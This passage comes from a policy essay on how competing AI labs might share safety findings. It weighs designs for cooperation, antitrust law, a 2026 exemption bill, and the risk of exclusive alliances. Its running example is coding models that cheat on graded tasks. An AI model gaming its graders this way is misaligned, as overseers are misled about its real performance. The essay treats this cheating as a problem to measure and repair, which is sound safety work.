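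The most cautious design is an interface test, in which each lab sends 1,000 of these tasks to the other's released model. Alder's model cheats on 12% of them and Birch's on 31%. With this many tasks, chance would usually shift either result by no more than three points, so it doesn't explain the difference. Birch learns that a much lower rate is possible, which may encourage it to look for a remedy. But neither lab learns whether the difference comes from the graders, the length of training or some later safety training. They also learn nothing about unreleased models.

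A neutral evaluator could find out more. Each lab gives it several versions of a model, saved at different points in training, and a confidential description of the graders. The evaluator finds that cheating grew during training at both labs but fell at Alder after a change to the grader.

The evaluator must then decide what to report. If it publishes only the average of the two final rates, 21.5%, Alder can double that figure and subtract its own 12% to get Birch's 31%. The evaluator could instead answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether each lab's rate is above 20%. But if Alder can keep choosing new thresholds, seven answers are enough to find Birch's rate to the nearest percentage point, because each answer halves the remaining range. The labs should therefore agree on the questions before the evaluator sees any data.

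Advice is harder to control. Once the evaluator has seen Alder's repair, it can't easily help Birch fix its grader without passing on Alder's idea. The labs would have to decide beforehand whether the evaluator may give such advice.

In the most open design, engineers from both labs form a joint team to study the transcripts, training curves and grader code. They have the best chance of finding the cause, including one that neither lab suspected. Birch's engineers will also learn the repair, roughly how long Alder trains its models and some of Alder's working habits.

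| Design | What each lab hands over | What its rival could learn | What the labs lose in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface test | Access to a released model | How often the model cheats, and that a lower rate is possible | The cause, the repair and any warning about unreleased models |
| Neutral evaluator | Saved versions and grader descriptions, seen only by the evaluator | The agreed findings, such as whether cheating grows during training | Direct discussion between engineers, and the repair unless Alder releases it |
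| Joint team | Transcripts, training curves, saved versions and grader code | The repair, the length of training and tacit skills | Little, if both sides are candid |

The neutral evaluator seems best for this comparison. It can show whether cheating grows with training, which is probably the most important safety question, and Alder can decide separately whether to share the repair. If Birch's models cheat at a dangerous rate, Alder can share the repair knowing roughly what it is giving away.

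### What competition law encourages labs to share

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat price-fixing and similar agreements as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

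Antitrust law therefore affects what an alliance covers even before the partners write an agreement. A cautious lawyer might let engineers compare jailbreaks but stop them from discussing prices, release dates or unreleased products. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025. The law already helps to contain model-specific secrets, but it also makes the exchange less useful for safety.

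Antitrust law offers much less protection against the spread of techniques. If Alder gives Birch a better grader, customers can choose between two good programming assistants instead of one, which an antitrust agency would generally welcome. The agency would worry more if Alder and Birch agreed to keep the grader from Cedar, so an agreement that keeps capabilities from spreading to other labs can itself create a legal risk.

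Supporters of reform think legal uncertainty prevents a lot of useful cooperation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, researchers need to warn each other quickly, but company lawyers can't approve these contacts without a slow review of the facts. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. A company can still ask for an official opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

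The article also cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. This helps explain how the labs can share signs of copying and still have no joint response.

Much of this evidence comes from people who want the law to change. The article discloses that its authors' institute advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, and it acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Even so, Meserole's account makes it fairly credible that antitrust law has narrowed what the labs discuss.

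Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. But legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that sharing through the government's automated system had fallen sharply since 2020.

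### The bill of July 2026

Two senators and two members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced a similar exemption for AI on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect cooperation on six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
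- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI becomes substantially harder for people to monitor, control or shut down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, either creating such a risk or acting for one of the four countries.

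Companies could exchange information about these risks, or assistance such as software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce one of the risks. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction. The public would have no right to see the notice, and ordinary sharing of information would not require one.

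The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the definition allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes. In court, they would have to prove that they probably met this test. The sharing provision would not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, monopolisation or exchanges of price and cost information.

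*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, focuses on distillation by foreign rivals. According to the summary, companies could share threat information and assistance. It does not mention joint delays. Google is among the bill's supporters.

The bill also contains a rule aimed at capability spillover. A company that receives information is protected only if it uses the information for a covered security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. Birch would therefore have a reason to separate its safety and commercial teams and to keep records of what passed between them.

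Alder's repaired grader shows the limits of that rule. The bill would cover the exchange if the cheating substantially weakened people's ability to oversee the model, but routine cheating on programming tests might not qualify. If it did, and Birch then used the repair mainly to sell a better programming assistant, Birch would lose its exemption. Alder could keep its own if it had shared in good faith. But Birch would then only be subject to ordinary antitrust law, which doesn't forbid a company to improve its product. Alder would still need a contract to have any claim against Birch.

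Under another provision, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an exchange, even one with a genuine safety purpose, by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. If a leak were large, the department could in principle argue that the exchange was spreading dangerous capabilities faster than it was improving safety, but nobody yet has the measurements needed to prove that.

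The bill's prospects were uncertain in mid-September. Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said it had become part of the annual defence bill. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but negotiations followed, so the final version might not include it. Claims Journal wrote that any AI proposal was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

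### The wider request to slow down

Some labs want permission for broader cooperation. When Dario Amodei called in September for slowing AI development, he also requested an exemption from the usual limits on cooperation between competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

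The July bill would also allow some joint delays, but it ties each one to a specific risk, a stated restriction and advance notice. A general agreement to develop AI more slowly would go much further than sharing safety findings. Felstead points out that courts could see even a pause after a failed safety test as a restriction on output, which is one of the clearest targets of antitrust law. An existing statute reduces the damages that companies may face over joint research, but it excludes agreements to restrict output.

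OpenAI's position conflicts with this request less than it may seem to. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, but he was describing their safety work, which need not include an agreement to slow down. The lawyer Evan Miller also writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

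Critics suspect that the largest companies want protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two antitrust agencies. He objected to companies seeking new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). "All of my alarm bells go off", he said, adding that the regulations would protect established companies from challengers. He was giving his own opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

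AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. These are allegations, and publicly calling for everyone to slow down is not the same as agreeing to do so. But the suit supports Just Security's point that reassurance from the agencies can't protect companies from private plaintiffs.

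Many antitrust specialists prefer something between a new exemption and the present uncertainty. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the unnamed experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Felstead notes that Ferguson voted against withdrawing the earlier guidelines, so Ferguson might accept some guidance too.

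Guidance would probably be enough for most exchanges of warnings and test results. It would be much weaker protection for an agreed slowdown, where the harm to competition is more obvious and a private lawsuit more likely to succeed.

### When a safe alliance becomes a club

An alliance that guards its findings closely will tend to exclude smaller developers. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members. Even if the Forum invited start-ups, they might struggle to meet strict conditions. A company with twelve engineers can't easily separate its safety staff from its training staff, because they are often the same people. The July bill would protect small companies as well as large ones, but it would not require an alliance to admit them. Small companies would also find the bill's requirements for internal controls harder to meet.

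The conflict is sharper with developers of open-weight models. If one of them used Alder's repair, anyone could download the improved model and train others on its outputs, so a closed alliance has reason to keep the repair from them. But these developers especially need warnings. Alder can add a filter to its service the same day it learns of a new jailbreak, while an open-weight developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a warning is most useful to it before release.

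The members' commercial interests make such decisions hard to trust. An alliance could exclude Cedar because it had poor security, or because it was winning customers from Alder. The two would look alike to outsiders, especially if the alliance kept its reasons confidential. The planned standards authority would face the same suspicion if its founders controlled both the technical rules and access to the findings.

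A 1945 Supreme Court case suggests one safeguard. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, barred members from selling its news to non-members and made it hard for a member's local competitor to join. The court ruled that these restrictions broke antitrust law. The agency could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing one. A safety alliance could adopt the same rule and have someone outside the member labs apply its security requirements. It could also send urgent warnings to every developer whose models might be affected, and share the details of repairs only with those that meet the requirements. Cedar would then learn that a common training method can produce cheating, even if it still had to find its own way to prevent the cheating.
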